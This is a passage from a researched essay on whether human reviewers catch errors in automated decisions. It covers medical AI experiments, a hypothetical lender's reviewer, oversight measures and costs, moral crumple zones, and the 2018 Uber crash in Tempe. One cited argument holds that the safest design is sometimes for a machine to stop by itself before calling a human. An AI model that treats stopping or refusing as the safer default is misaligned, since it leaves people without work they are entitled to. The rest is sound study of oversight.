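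That percentage sounds worse than it is. It is high partly because the AI had helped remove many other mistakes, 833 by the researchers' count. When the AI was wrong, the clinicians still reached the right diagnosis about two-thirds of the time. Some of the 132 mistakes may also be due to chance, since people do not always give the same answer twice. In about 60 readings, clinicians changed a wrong answer to the right one even though the AI's advice was wrong. Still, all 20 participants the researchers interviewed denied that the AI had misled them.

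In a French experiment reported in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists reviewed first readings of 220 women's mammograms. An AI had made half of the first readings and another radiologist the other half, which allows a direct comparison between checking a machine and checking a colleague. Across 1,760 readings of single breasts, the first readers made 446 errors. The reviewers corrected 213 of these but made 68 correct readings wrong, which left 301 errors.

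Reviewers were more critical of the AI's first readings than of those by humans. After accounting for whether the first reading was correct, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the AI had done that reading. Telling reviewers who had done the first reading also raised the share of cases in which they corrected an error, from 13.6 percent to 19.1 percent. But final accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader, at 80.8 percent compared with 85.0 percent for human first readers, because the AI raised more false alarms than the reviewers could clear. They dismissed most of its marks on large harmless calcium deposits, but only about a fifth of those on harmless lumps.

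The rates in this table follow from the published figures. The last column applies the break-even formula.

| Experiment | System or first reader wrong | Catch rate | Wrongful override rate | Catch rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced | 30% | 20% | 20% | 47% |
| Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced | 30% | 46% | 18% | 41% |
| Knee MRI | 9% | 67% | 0.7% | 7% |
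| Sossavi and colleagues | 25% | 48% | 5% | 15% |

Catch rates range from 20 to 67 percent, so it is hard to generalize about how well people spot machine errors. Wrongful override rates vary even more. The knee specialists would have been useful even with a far lower catch rate, because they rarely overrode a correct answer.

Explaining the system's output does not reliably help reviewers catch its mistakes. Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* describes an experiment in which physicians received AI advice with one of two kinds of explanation. With "local" explanations, which concern the particular image, physicians were right 92.8 percent of the time when the advice was correct and 23.6 percent when it was wrong. With "global" explanations, which concern the system more generally, the figures were 85.3 and 26.1 percent. The local explanations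 made correct advice more effective but did not protect physicians from wrong advice. Miliard's *JAMA research* reports a 2023 trial with American hospital clinicians in which explanations likewise did little to offset the harm from a biased model.

Reviewers trained in AI can also be misled by its mistakes. Sánchez describes a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of training in AI. Some received ordinary suggestions from a language model, and others received suggestions with serious errors planted in three of six cases. The second group reasoned less accurately, so the training did not prevent the errors from doing damage. It may have reduced the damage, but the trial could not test this because it included no untrained physicians.

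### Why reviewers go along with errors

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two forms of automation bias. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong output despite evidence against it, as the baker's reviewer did. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm, as with the cancers that the AI missed. People also follow wrong advice from other people. In one experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice misled physicians about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

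People can also trust a system too little. After seeing it make mistakes, some users stop trusting it even where it is better than they are. This "algorithm aversion" raises the wrongful override rate. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, researchers have mostly observed automation bias in diagnosis, where there is a fact to find, and aversion in forecasting, where even a good prediction often turns out wrong. A credit score is a forecast, but the error in the baker's file was factual, so the same reviewer could easily distrust a sound score and still accept an incorrect record.

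Anchoring also makes reviewers more likely to miss the system's mistakes. Someone who sees an answer first tends to start from it and look for reasons to move away, when he should start from the evidence. Pesapane's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* describes this as a risk for radiologists who open the AI's reading before forming their own. The lender's reviewer sees the recommendation first, so he already has a conclusion in mind if he ever reaches the bank statements.

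Reviewers also find it hard to stay alert for rare errors. At an error rate of 4 percent, a reviewer who checks 300 files a day sees about twelve errors, and nobody tells him afterwards which files were wrong. Sánchez notes that vigilance declines with fatigue, interruptions and heavy caseloads. In the experiments in the table, by contrast, 9 to 30 percent of the outputs were wrong, and the sessions ended after a limited number of images. Reviewers who use a good system daily may therefore catch a smaller share of its errors than these participants did.

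Earlier research summarised by De-Arteaga and colleagues found that people rely more on the machine when they are short of time or when the task is difficult. Having the machine's help can also lead people to spend less time on each case, even when no manager asks them to. In the knee experiment, average reading time fell from 14.0 seconds to 9.4 with the AI. The faster reading did no harm when the AI was right, which was most of the time.

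Reviewers may lose the skill they need to check the system. The main evidence comes from real work at four Polish endoscopy centres. Sánchez reports that 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of unassisted colonoscopies in the three months before their centres introduced AI, and in 22.4 percent of those in the three months after. A change in patients or a seasonal effect could explain some of the fall, and nobody knows whether it lasts. But it is worrying for any arrangement that relies on experts to step in when the software fails.

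Some reviewers notice a mistake but let it pass. The EDPS points out that an operator may fear the consequences of overriding a recommendation that later proves correct. The law can add to this fear. According to Sánchez, a doctor may be liable for a misdiagnosis after following wrong advice, or for ignoring available information after rejecting correct advice.

At the lender, the reviewer's incentives are more lopsided. If he overrides a refusal and the borrower defaults, his written explanation for the override is in the file. If he approves the refusal of a good customer, she goes elsewhere and the lender never learns of the mistake. A reviewer who wanted to protect himself would approve the refusal, even if he had all day to read the application.

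### Errors that no single file reveals

None of these explanations covers cases in which the reviewer has no access to the evidence of a mistake. Hundreds of American hospitals used a model meant to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays and found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 percent of its alerts were false. Sánchez explains that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, so they can't judge how the model performs across a population.

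Discrimination is similarly hard to catch. The baker's bank statements could show that a debt was not hers, but nothing in her file could show whether the software scores women lower than men with equally sound finances. In an experiment with about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight prevents such discrimination. Participants made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a discriminatory AI or one designed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow either AI's recommendations, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination.

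Participants' choices were less biased by gender with the fair AI, though their own prejudices still affected the results. In later interviews, they said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. This was an experiment rather than daily lending, but the participants did such work for a living. For this kind of error, the choice of software mattered more than having a reviewer.

### Are people and machines better together?

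A reviewer who catches few errors might still improve decisions by adding his own knowledge. In the more than 100 experiments pooled in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), humans and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

Adding a person does not always make results worse. Each experiment compared the human and AI together with whichever did better alone. The combination outperformed both when humans were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Wilson and colleagues conclude that a better model may therefore lead to worse results from the combination. They also note that the losses occurred in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. Reviewing loans, claims or job applications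 is a decision task, and organisations tend to buy software for it because they expect the software to be better than people.

*AutoAnalysis* (2026) describes a meta-analysis that AI agents run and update as new experiments appear. It also finds a shortfall against the better party, of 0.35 standard deviations (interval 0.18 to 0.52). This interval overlaps considerably with the earlier one, so the larger estimate is not clear evidence that the problem has grown.

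In a trial reported by Sánchez, 50 American physicians scored a median of 74 percent on difficult written cases with their usual reference tools and 76 percent when they could also consult GPT-4, a language model from 2023. The model alone scored 92 percent, 16 points higher than the physicians who could consult it. Nobody measured why, but the physicians may have asked poor questions, stuck to their first diagnosis or rejected advice that contradicted it. Checking a diagnosis also takes much the same reasoning as making one, so a doctor who cannot solve a case may be unable to tell that the model has solved it.

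The baker's lender is in a similar position. If its scoring software predicts defaults better than the reviewer does, his hunches about who will repay will mostly make the results worse. He can still help where he has information the software lacks or has got wrong.

### Results from real work

Medical screening provides good evidence that people and AI can work well together outside the laboratory. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. Sánchez reports that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and that AI reduced their reading workload by 44 percent. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds, which would include many that the readers had missed, were no more common with AI. The trial measured how well radiologists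 and AI performed together, but not how many of the AI's mistakes the radiologists caught.

These results are compatible with the failures that Taib and colleagues observed. An AI can do more good by finding many cancers than harm by leading readers to overlook others. The eye-tracking study focused on cases where the AI failed, which are far rarer in ordinary screening. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) also found that radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI and spent more of their time looking at suspicious areas.

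Outside medicine, the best evidence on decisions about people's lives comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff at the county's child abuse and neglect hotline decide which calls to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that used official records to score each case from 1 to 20 for the risk of later harm. If the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home was high enough, the tool flagged the case for investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to drop it.

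Some of the scores were wrong because database queries had returned zeros instead of the real values, so the tool calculated risk from incomplete histories. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores for 11,802 referrals and compared them with what staff had done. Researchers could not ethically have introduced such errors on purpose, because the cases involved real children.

The staff took the tool into account. Before its introduction they investigated 58 percent of the cases it would have flagged, and afterwards 71 percent. But they also used their own judgement. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose true score was higher, and only about 30 percent of the rest. Home visits supported their judgement. Social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose displayed scores had been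 too low, compared with 15 percent of the other investigated families in that range.

Staff were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 57 percent of the cases that the tool had flagged by mistake, compared with 66 percent of all flagged cases. These figures do not show exactly how often staff caught errors or wrongly overrode the tool, because the score was only one of several things they had to consider, and dropping a correctly flagged case could be the right decision. The error in the baker's file was of this harder-to-spot kind, since it made her look riskier than she was.

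Several features of the hotline probably helped staff catch bad scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention that staff could still see the original records, had time to inspect them and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The researchers do not know whether people hired later would do as well. The staff corrected cases one at a time without discovering the fault causing the bad scores.

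The evidence from other settings is weaker. The EDPS cites police in Durham, England, who had the final say over an algorithm's assessment of whether suspects would reoffend but frequently followed it. This is a reason for concern, but on its own it does not show that officers missed errors, because they may have agreed with the algorithm when it was right.

### Green's objection to oversight policies

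Some policies allow a government to use a risky algorithm on condition that a person oversees it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argued that these policies start from a false premise. In a passage that Wilson and colleagues quote, Green calls it an unexamined assumption "that people are able to effectively oversee algorithmic decision-making". If they are not, requiring oversight reassures people without protecting them.

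Green goes further and argues that requiring human review can do harm. An agency that had to defend a flawed algorithm on its merits might have to fix or abandon it. Assigning a person to catch the errors lets the agency adopt the algorithm anyway and avoid accountability when it hurts someone.

People did correct errors in both the Allegheny and knee studies, which counts against a sweeping version of the claim. Defenders of human review may well also be right that Green's evidence reflects bad working conditions, and that a reviewer with time and the right records would do better. But most of the policies Green criticises allow an algorithm to be used without requiring evidence that reviewers have the time and records they need, or that review works when they do.

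The laws on private companies in Colorado and Europe also set no minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch. A reviewer could therefore meet all of Colorado's conditions and still catch only 15 percent of the errors.

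## What conditions make human review work?

Reviewers in the medical experiments caught anywhere from 20 to 67 percent of the errors in front of them. Some of that spread comes from the people and the task, but the organisation that employs the reviewer controls much of the rest. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the idea that oversight exists to reduce risk, and ask what a person needs in order to do that. They arrive at four conditions:

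- causal power, meaning that some action open to her would avert the harm;
- epistemic access, meaning that she knows enough to recognise the risk and choose that action;
- self-control, meaning that she can decide on the action and carry it through;
- fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for everyone affected.

The EDPS built the practical advice in its 2025 report on these four.

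### What the lender's reviewer lacks

The baker's reviewer comes closest to having causal power, since his override button works and is not one of the "pseudo-options" that Sterz and colleagues rule out, such as a stop button that does nothing. But if the written explanation takes three minutes, each override uses up the time allowed for almost two other files. Managers can also take the power away. Polish job centres used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers could formally change the category, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or forbade it.

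He has much less epistemic access, because the bank statements are two screens away and nobody has told him that the credit agency sometimes mixes people up. Sterz and colleagues point out that the EU AI Act's list of what an overseer must be able to do mentions interpreting the system's output but not its input, and in the baker's case the problem was in the input.

The job itself can undermine a reviewer's self-control. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who watches a fleet of self-driving vehicles, work so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. Reviewing three hundred loan files a day, nearly all of them correctly scored, could have the same effect.

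The reviewer has nothing against the baker, but his intentions are to meet his target and stay out of trouble, and both give him a reason to click "approve". The EDPS describes a similar problem in Robodebt, an Australian scheme that issued automated debt notices to welfare recipients. Staff in theory had the power and knowledge to stop a bad notice, but their targets rewarded volume.

The lender can use the four conditions to find what is missing, but not to determine how many minutes a file needs. Sterz and colleagues acknowledge that words like "sufficient" are vague, and they defend the vagueness by arguing that different settings demand different amounts of knowledge and power. The lender therefore has to look at evidence on particular measures.

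### Which measures have researchers tested?

The best-tested idea is to have reviewers judge a case before they see the system's answer. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked 150 people in Spain to judge three defendants from witness statements, with help from a supposed AI that was wrong about the third. Of those who judged the third defendant before seeing the AI's answer, 66.2 percent were right, compared with 36.8 percent of those who saw the answer first.

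Judging before seeing the AI's answer had two drawbacks. When the AI was right, only 35.1 percent of the people who had not yet seen its answer judged both of those cases correctly, against 63.2 percent of those who had. And when the AI was wrong, most of the benefit disappeared once the people who had judged first saw its answer and had to confirm or change it. Only 43.2 percent then chose correctly, against 34.2 percent of those who had seen the AI's answer from the start, a gap that could be due to chance. A lender that adopted this measure should probably send disagreements to a second reader, because a reviewer working alone may abandon a sound first judgement after seeing the system's answer.

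Judging first is one of several "cognitive forcing" measures, which interrupt people before they can accept an answer automatically. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that such measures reduced reliance on wrong AI advice more than explanations did, though mainly among people who enjoy effortful thinking. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing measures failed to reduce bias in judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), participants in earlier studies often found the most effective measures frustrating or cumbersome.

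The evidence for showing the system's uncertainty is mixed. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment in which confidence scores helped people match their trust to the model's reliability. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites another in which phrases like "I'm not sure, but" made people less likely to accept wrong answers, though the effect depended on the exact wording. Sterz and colleagues describe the benefits of confidence scores as inconsistent across studies. A confidence score would have done little for the baker, because the software treated the default as a fact about her and could have given a high score while describing someone else.

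Access to the primary evidence may help reviewers most when it makes a decision easy to check. *AI Watchdog* summarises five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less work than solving the problem from scratch. This suggests putting the bank statements beside the score, opened at the month of the alleged default, so that the reviewer can check the claim in seconds. Pointing reviewers to the evidence may not be enough, however. In the tutoring decisions studied in *AI Knows Best?* (2025), highlighting relevant passages had no notable effect on over-reliance, and showing the AI's written reasoning increased it.

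There is less experimental evidence for protecting reviewers who override the system. The EDPS wants organisations to ensure that reviewers don't fear the consequences of overriding, and Sterz and colleagues suspect that someone who must file a report after each override will sometimes let an error pass. Both points are plausible. The lender could easily address the second by asking for one written sentence for every decision, including approvals.

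The EDPS recommends showing operators real failures of the system during training, and cites research in which this reduced automation bias. General instruction seems less effective, since planted errors still misled physicians who had taken a 20-hour AI course.

The case for rotating reviewers rests on reasoning alone. Laux, whose proposal the EDPS summarises, wants term limits or rotation to keep overseers from growing too close to the institution they check. He also wants several people to share important decisions. The EDPS adds that two reviewers can work in sequence, or in parallel without seeing each other's answers, so that the first opinion doesn't influence the second. But when a lender's reviewer moves on after six months, the lender loses what he has learned about bad credit records.

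Most of these experiments lasted an hour or less, while reviewers do the job for years. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they checked an AI assistant's conversations with statistics students. The tutors had to review only five conversations a week but still called the work repetitive and "like a chore". They did not know exactly how the assistant should behave, or whether their comments changed anything.

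The researchers then redesigned the tutors' screen. A filter that let tutors choose which conversations to read made the work more stimulating, and a page for sharing odd cases gave them some sense of community. The tutors still doubted whether their comments mattered, reasonably, since the team used those comments to update the assistant only once. The study covered only eight tutors at one university and did not measure how many errors they caught. But the lender's reviewer works under worse conditions, since he reads three hundred files a day, can't choose them, and never learns what happened to them.

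### What does careful review cost?

Suppose the lender handles 10,000 applications a month and a careful reading takes ten minutes. Reading them all would take about 1,667 hours, or 12 full-time reviewers who each spend 140 hours a month on files. At the current 96 seconds per file, it takes 267 hours, or about two reviewers. At 30 seconds, it would take 83 hours, and one reviewer could finish with more than a week to spare.

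The same 83 hours would also allow a ten-minute reading of 500 files. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists faced a similar choice. They had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 answers to lecturers' real exam and exercise questions, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often checked every answer in turn, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about approaches such as concentrating on borderline answers or on the kinds of mistake they had learned to expect from the AI.

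### Which cases should people review?

The lender could review every file, a random sample, only the files where the software is uncertain, or only the refusals that applicants contest. To compare these options, suppose again that 400 of the 10,000 outputs are wrong, and that reviewers with ten minutes a file catch 40 percent of the errors they see and wrongly override 1 percent of the correct outputs. Suppose too that 300 of the 4,000 refusals are wrong, and that half of all the errors are in the 1,000 files that score within 20 points of the cut-off. For appeals, the table uses Cigna's estimate that 5 percent of people contest a refusal.

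| Files reviewed | Hours a month | Errors caught | Errors added | Errors left | What escapes review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 1,667 | 160 | 96 | 336 | Faults that show only across many files |
| Random sample of 500 | 83 | 8 | 5 | 397 | 95 percent of errors, of every kind |
| 1,000 uncertain files | 167 | 80 | 8 | 328 | Errors the software is confident about |
| 200 appeals | 33 | 6 | 2 | 396 | Wrong approvals, and wrong refusals that nobody contests |

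On these assumptions, reviewing only the uncertain files leaves fewer errors than reviewing everything and takes a tenth of the hours. One in five of the uncertain files has a wrong output, so review corrects more errors than it adds if reviewers are more than four times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one. Across all the files, they would have to be more than 24 times as likely. The difference in errors is small, because reviewing the other 9,000 files corrects 80 errors and adds 88. If reviewers caught 45 percent of the errors in those files instead of 40, they would correct 90, and reviewing everything would leave slightly fewer errors.

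Some systems make this selection formally. In conformal prediction, which Sterz and colleagues describe, the software produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set holds a single answer, the decision goes ahead, and if it holds several, a person picks among them. In certain tasks, restricting people's choice to the set made the final decisions more accurate. The person still needs to know the work. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) argues that experts are relieved when a system withholds its advice, while less expert users must decide for themselves and also wonder why the system gave none.

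Review would have missed the baker's case. Her score of 571 is 29 points below the cut-off, outside the band, and nothing in the software's data indicated that the default on her record might be wrong.

Reviewing a random sample directly corrects almost none of the errors, and the EDPS objects that sampling usually happens after the decisions have taken effect, so people outside the sample get no remedy. But the lender can use the sample to find the causes of errors. If several errors trace back to the credit agency confusing people with the same name, the lender can fix the matching for all 10,000 applicants. This requires good readers. The sample contains about 20 errors, and readers who catch 40 percent of them will find eight and report an error rate of 1.6 percent instead of the true 4 percent.

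Appeals take little reviewer time, and they bring in information that no reviewer has, such as an applicant's knowledge that a debt is not hers. But even perfect reviewers would correct only 15 errors this way, because so few people appeal. A sensible lender would combine the methods by reading uncertain files carefully, checking a small random sample to find faults at the source, and allowing appeals for errors like the baker's.

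### How to measure whether review works

The one figure organisations usually have is the override rate, which is how often reviewers disagree with the system. The EDPS cites an audit which found that Spanish police followed VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95 percent of cases. Agudo and colleagues cite a report that officials in Catalonia disagreed only 3.2 percent of the time with RisCanvi, which rates prisoners' risk of reoffending. These figures may reflect rubber-stamping, but flawless reviewers of a system that was right 97 percent of the time would also agree with it 97 percent of the time.

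A high override rate doesn't show that human review works either. Two reviewers could each override the decisions in 256 of 10,000 files. One might correct 160 errors and make 96 new ones, while the other, picking files at random, might correct about 10 and make 246. Because their override rates are the same, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) counts "corrective" and "detrimental" overrides separately.

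Agreement is also ambiguous. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that a person who agrees with the AI may have relied on it or may have reached the same answer independently, and only a record of the person's first judgement can show which. The override rate does, however, limit how many errors a reviewer can be catching. If the software is wrong in 4 percent of cases and a reviewer overrides 1 percent, the reviewer is catching at most a quarter of the errors.

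To measure the catch rate itself, an organisation can add cases it knows to be wrong to the reviewers' queue. Airports already do this with Threat Image Projection, which adds fictional weapons to X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable moments and immediately tells screeners whether they spotted them. The EDPS recommends it as a model. The lender could add a stranger's debt to old applications and mix them into the daily queue, making sure that no letters go out for these test cases.

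Suppose reviewers catch 80 of 200 such files, a catch rate of 40 percent. The standard error is the square root of 0.4 × 0.6 / 200, or about 3.5 percentage points, which gives a 95 percent interval of roughly 33 to 47 percent. A senior colleague can check the wrongful override rate by rereading the 256 real overrides, which takes about 43 hours. If she confirms that reviewers wrongly change 1 percent of correct outputs, they need a catch rate of 24 percent to break even. The whole interval lies above 24 percent, so these reviewers are worth having.

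The result applies only to the kinds of error the lender thought to plant. Reviewers will seem better than they are if the fakes are crude or if they know about the test. Planted files also can't expose discrimination that shows up only when someone compares thousands of decisions. Still, they give reviewers the feedback that the tutors did not get, and a regulator could ask to see the results.

### Should the institution have to prove it first?

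This kind of test normally happens after the system is in use, if at all. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green proposes that before a government agency adopts an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, it should have to publish a report that justifies using the algorithm at all and gives evidence that the planned oversight works. The oversight would be presumed not to work until the agency showed otherwise. The agency would test people working with the algorithm, first lay volunteers and then its own staff, and would plan how to monitor staff afterwards, for instance by checking overrides for racial disparities.

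The public or an elected body would then decide whether to allow the system. Green bases this on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. The proposal is partly meant to shift responsibility to the agency's leaders. If a flawed system does harm, the argument will be about whether the agency should have adopted it, and its leaders will find it harder to blame the clerk who approved the decision.

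The obvious objection to these conditions is their cost. If deciding a loan without software takes fifteen minutes, the lender needs 18 people for its 10,000 applications. With software and ten-minute reviews, it still needs 12, so it loses two-thirds of the expected saving in staff and must also pay for the software and the tests. These costs might lead a small agency to give up on a tool that would have helped people.

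This objection has some merit, especially as Green's proposal falls back on unaided human decisions in doubtful cases without requiring the same proof that they are any good. A fair test would compare the reviewed system with the clerks it replaces. But if careful review wipes out the saving from automation, the saving came from deciding without careful review, and the institution should have to defend that openly. It may have a good defence, such as software that is more accurate than its staff. Testing is also cheaper than reviewing every file, and it may show that reviewing a tenth of them is enough.

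### When to drop the software, or the reviewer

Some systems should not be used, however good the reviewer is. The EDPS says organisations should reject systems such as software that claims to recognise job applicants' emotions. For the rest, Green asks how much the decision depends on individual discretion and how trustworthy the algorithm is, given the stakes. People should decide alone when the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy. The decision should be left mostly to the algorithm when it needs little discretion and the algorithm has passed rigorous and open tests, because too much human involvement could make the results worse. In mixed cases, people should decide, using the algorithm only if trials show that it improves their decisions.

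An institution should not automate a decision if it considers the software too risky to run without a reviewer and cannot show, through seeded tests, that its reviewers catch the errors it fears. This rule matters most when nobody can undo the harm, as with the use of force, because audits and appeals come too late.

If the software is acceptable on its own and reviewers add more errors than they remove, the institution should drop routine review where the law allows and spend the money on other quality control. It would still need to test the software before release, audit samples, and give appeals to someone with the time and power to reverse the result. At the baker's lender, the most useful change might be to send each applicant the list of debts on her file before deciding and ask whether they are hers, which would not require a reviewer.

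## Is the person who signed off the one responsible?

The only name in the lender's log for the decision to refuse the baker is the reviewer's. A manager who looks into her complaint will find that the reviewer clicked "approve" on the refusal even though her bank statements contradicted it. He is therefore the easiest person to blame, whether or not he deserves it.

Since Aristotle, most philosophers have held that people are morally responsible for an action only if they had control over it and knew, or were in a position to know, what they were doing.

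### The reviewer's share

The reviewer had control over the baker's file, but not over all his files at once, because ten minutes on her application would have used up the time for about six others.

The reviewer did not know that the default belonged to someone else. Ignorance excuses a person only if it is not their own fault, so a driver who misses a red light while texting is not excused by having failed to see it. The reviewer's ignorance looks like his fault if we consider only this file, because the evidence was two screens away, but it looks more like a condition of the job given that he reviews three hundred files a day.

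He did know that he was approving files he had not read. With each click he implied that a person had considered the case, and he could have told his manager that this was untrue. It is easier to blame him for staying silent than for the mistake about the baker, though a clerk who complains about his targets takes a risk. The manager meets both conditions more fully, because he or she set the target and could work out that nobody reads a loan file in 96 seconds.

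Darapaneni and colleagues take a similar view of the law in their example of a reviewer who approves three hundred proposals a day from an AI agent. They treat oversight as a safety measure that the company must provide, and say the company remains accountable for the use of personal data, whoever approves the proposals. They see the reviewer's approvals as evidence that the company designed its oversight badly. They add that no court has yet divided responsibility between the organisation behind an AI agent and the person reviewing its work. An employer normally pays for its employees' mistakes, so the reviewer has less to fear from the baker's claim for money than from losing his job or, if someone dies, being prosecuted.

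### Moral crumple zones

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that the human in an automated system can absorb blame in the same way, which protects the technology's reputation at the expense of its nearest operator. Elish defined a moral crumple zone as the misattribution of responsibility to a person who had limited control over the system. This can happen without anyone planning it, as a result of how the system is designed and how journalists and investigators describe an accident.

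Her main examples are the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. At Three Mile Island, operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and early headlines blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for the level of cooling water, so the operators inferred it from the level in another tank and were misled because that tank stayed full. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogging that set off the accident.

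On Flight 447, ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot handed over control, and a pilot raised the nose until the plane stalled. When the nose was far too high, the computer rejected the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. All 228 people on board died. Airbus already knew that ice could block these sensors and had begun replacing them, but had not yet replaced the ones on this plane.

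The operators made serious errors in both cases. Elish objects to accounts that blame only them, but she does not think every automated system produces a scapegoat. In the 1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the blame went to its manufacturer. The press reported the accidents almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced them to the software. The technicians also had no way to see that anything was wrong. Elish expects crumple zones mainly where an accident gets immediate publicity and the operator could apparently have prevented it. An override button makes the operator seem able to prevent an accident even if there is no time to press it.

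*The Law of Stop* (2026) likewise argues that oversight rules push liability onto frontline staff who lack control, and notes that such a person has also been called a "liability sponge". It argues that the safest design is sometimes for the machine to stop by itself before it calls a human.

### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was behind the wheel. She was "on the loop", meaning that the car drove itself unless she intervened.

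The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Software | Driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects her and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
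| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "other" and "vehicle", and predicts no collision | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle outside the car's path | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and holds off braking for one second | Still looking down |
| 1 | Still holding off | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Eyes on the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Starts to steer left |

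The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour, and Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Its designers had also not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. They had added the one-second hold because they feared false alarms would make the car brake violently and needlessly. The driver got no alert during that second. If hard braking could no longer prevent a crash after the hold, the software would not brake hard just to soften the impact.

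The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road, assuming the sensors worked perfectly. The factory braking system avoided hitting her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 miles an hour in the other three.

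Vasquez had been streaming a television show on her phone throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards the phone. She told investigators that just before the crash she had been using the tablet that showed the route and let her log unusual events. But according to the tablet's data, she had not touched it for about 19 minutes. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start reacting and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

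The board named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also found that Uber had contributed through poor risk assessment, poor supervision of its drivers and a lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that nearly always works. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one so that it could run more cars. It had cameras pointing at its drivers but rarely checked the video. Between April 2017 and February 2018, those checks caught 18 drivers breaking its ban on phones, and Uber dismissed nine of them. The division that ran the tests had no safety department and no formal safety plan.

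The NTSB does not assign legal fault, and US law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages. Prosecutors had to decide for themselves, and they treated the company and the driver very differently. County attorney Sheila Polk took the case because the local prosecutor had worked with Uber before. In a March 2019 letter, she wrote that she found no basis for criminal liability for the company. The law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that her office gave no reasons. According to Fortune (2019), she also advised the police to investigate the driver further.

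Uber settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash. In September 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and nobody else faced charges. Vasquez pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023). *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* reports that the court could reduce her felony to a misdemeanour if she completed probation.

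Vasquez fits Elish's definition of a moral crumple zone only in part. She had working brakes and a steering wheel, she knew the rule against phones, and she would probably have seen Herzberg if she had been watching the road. She deserves a share of the blame, and a bigger one than the baker's reviewer, who kept to his employer's rules.

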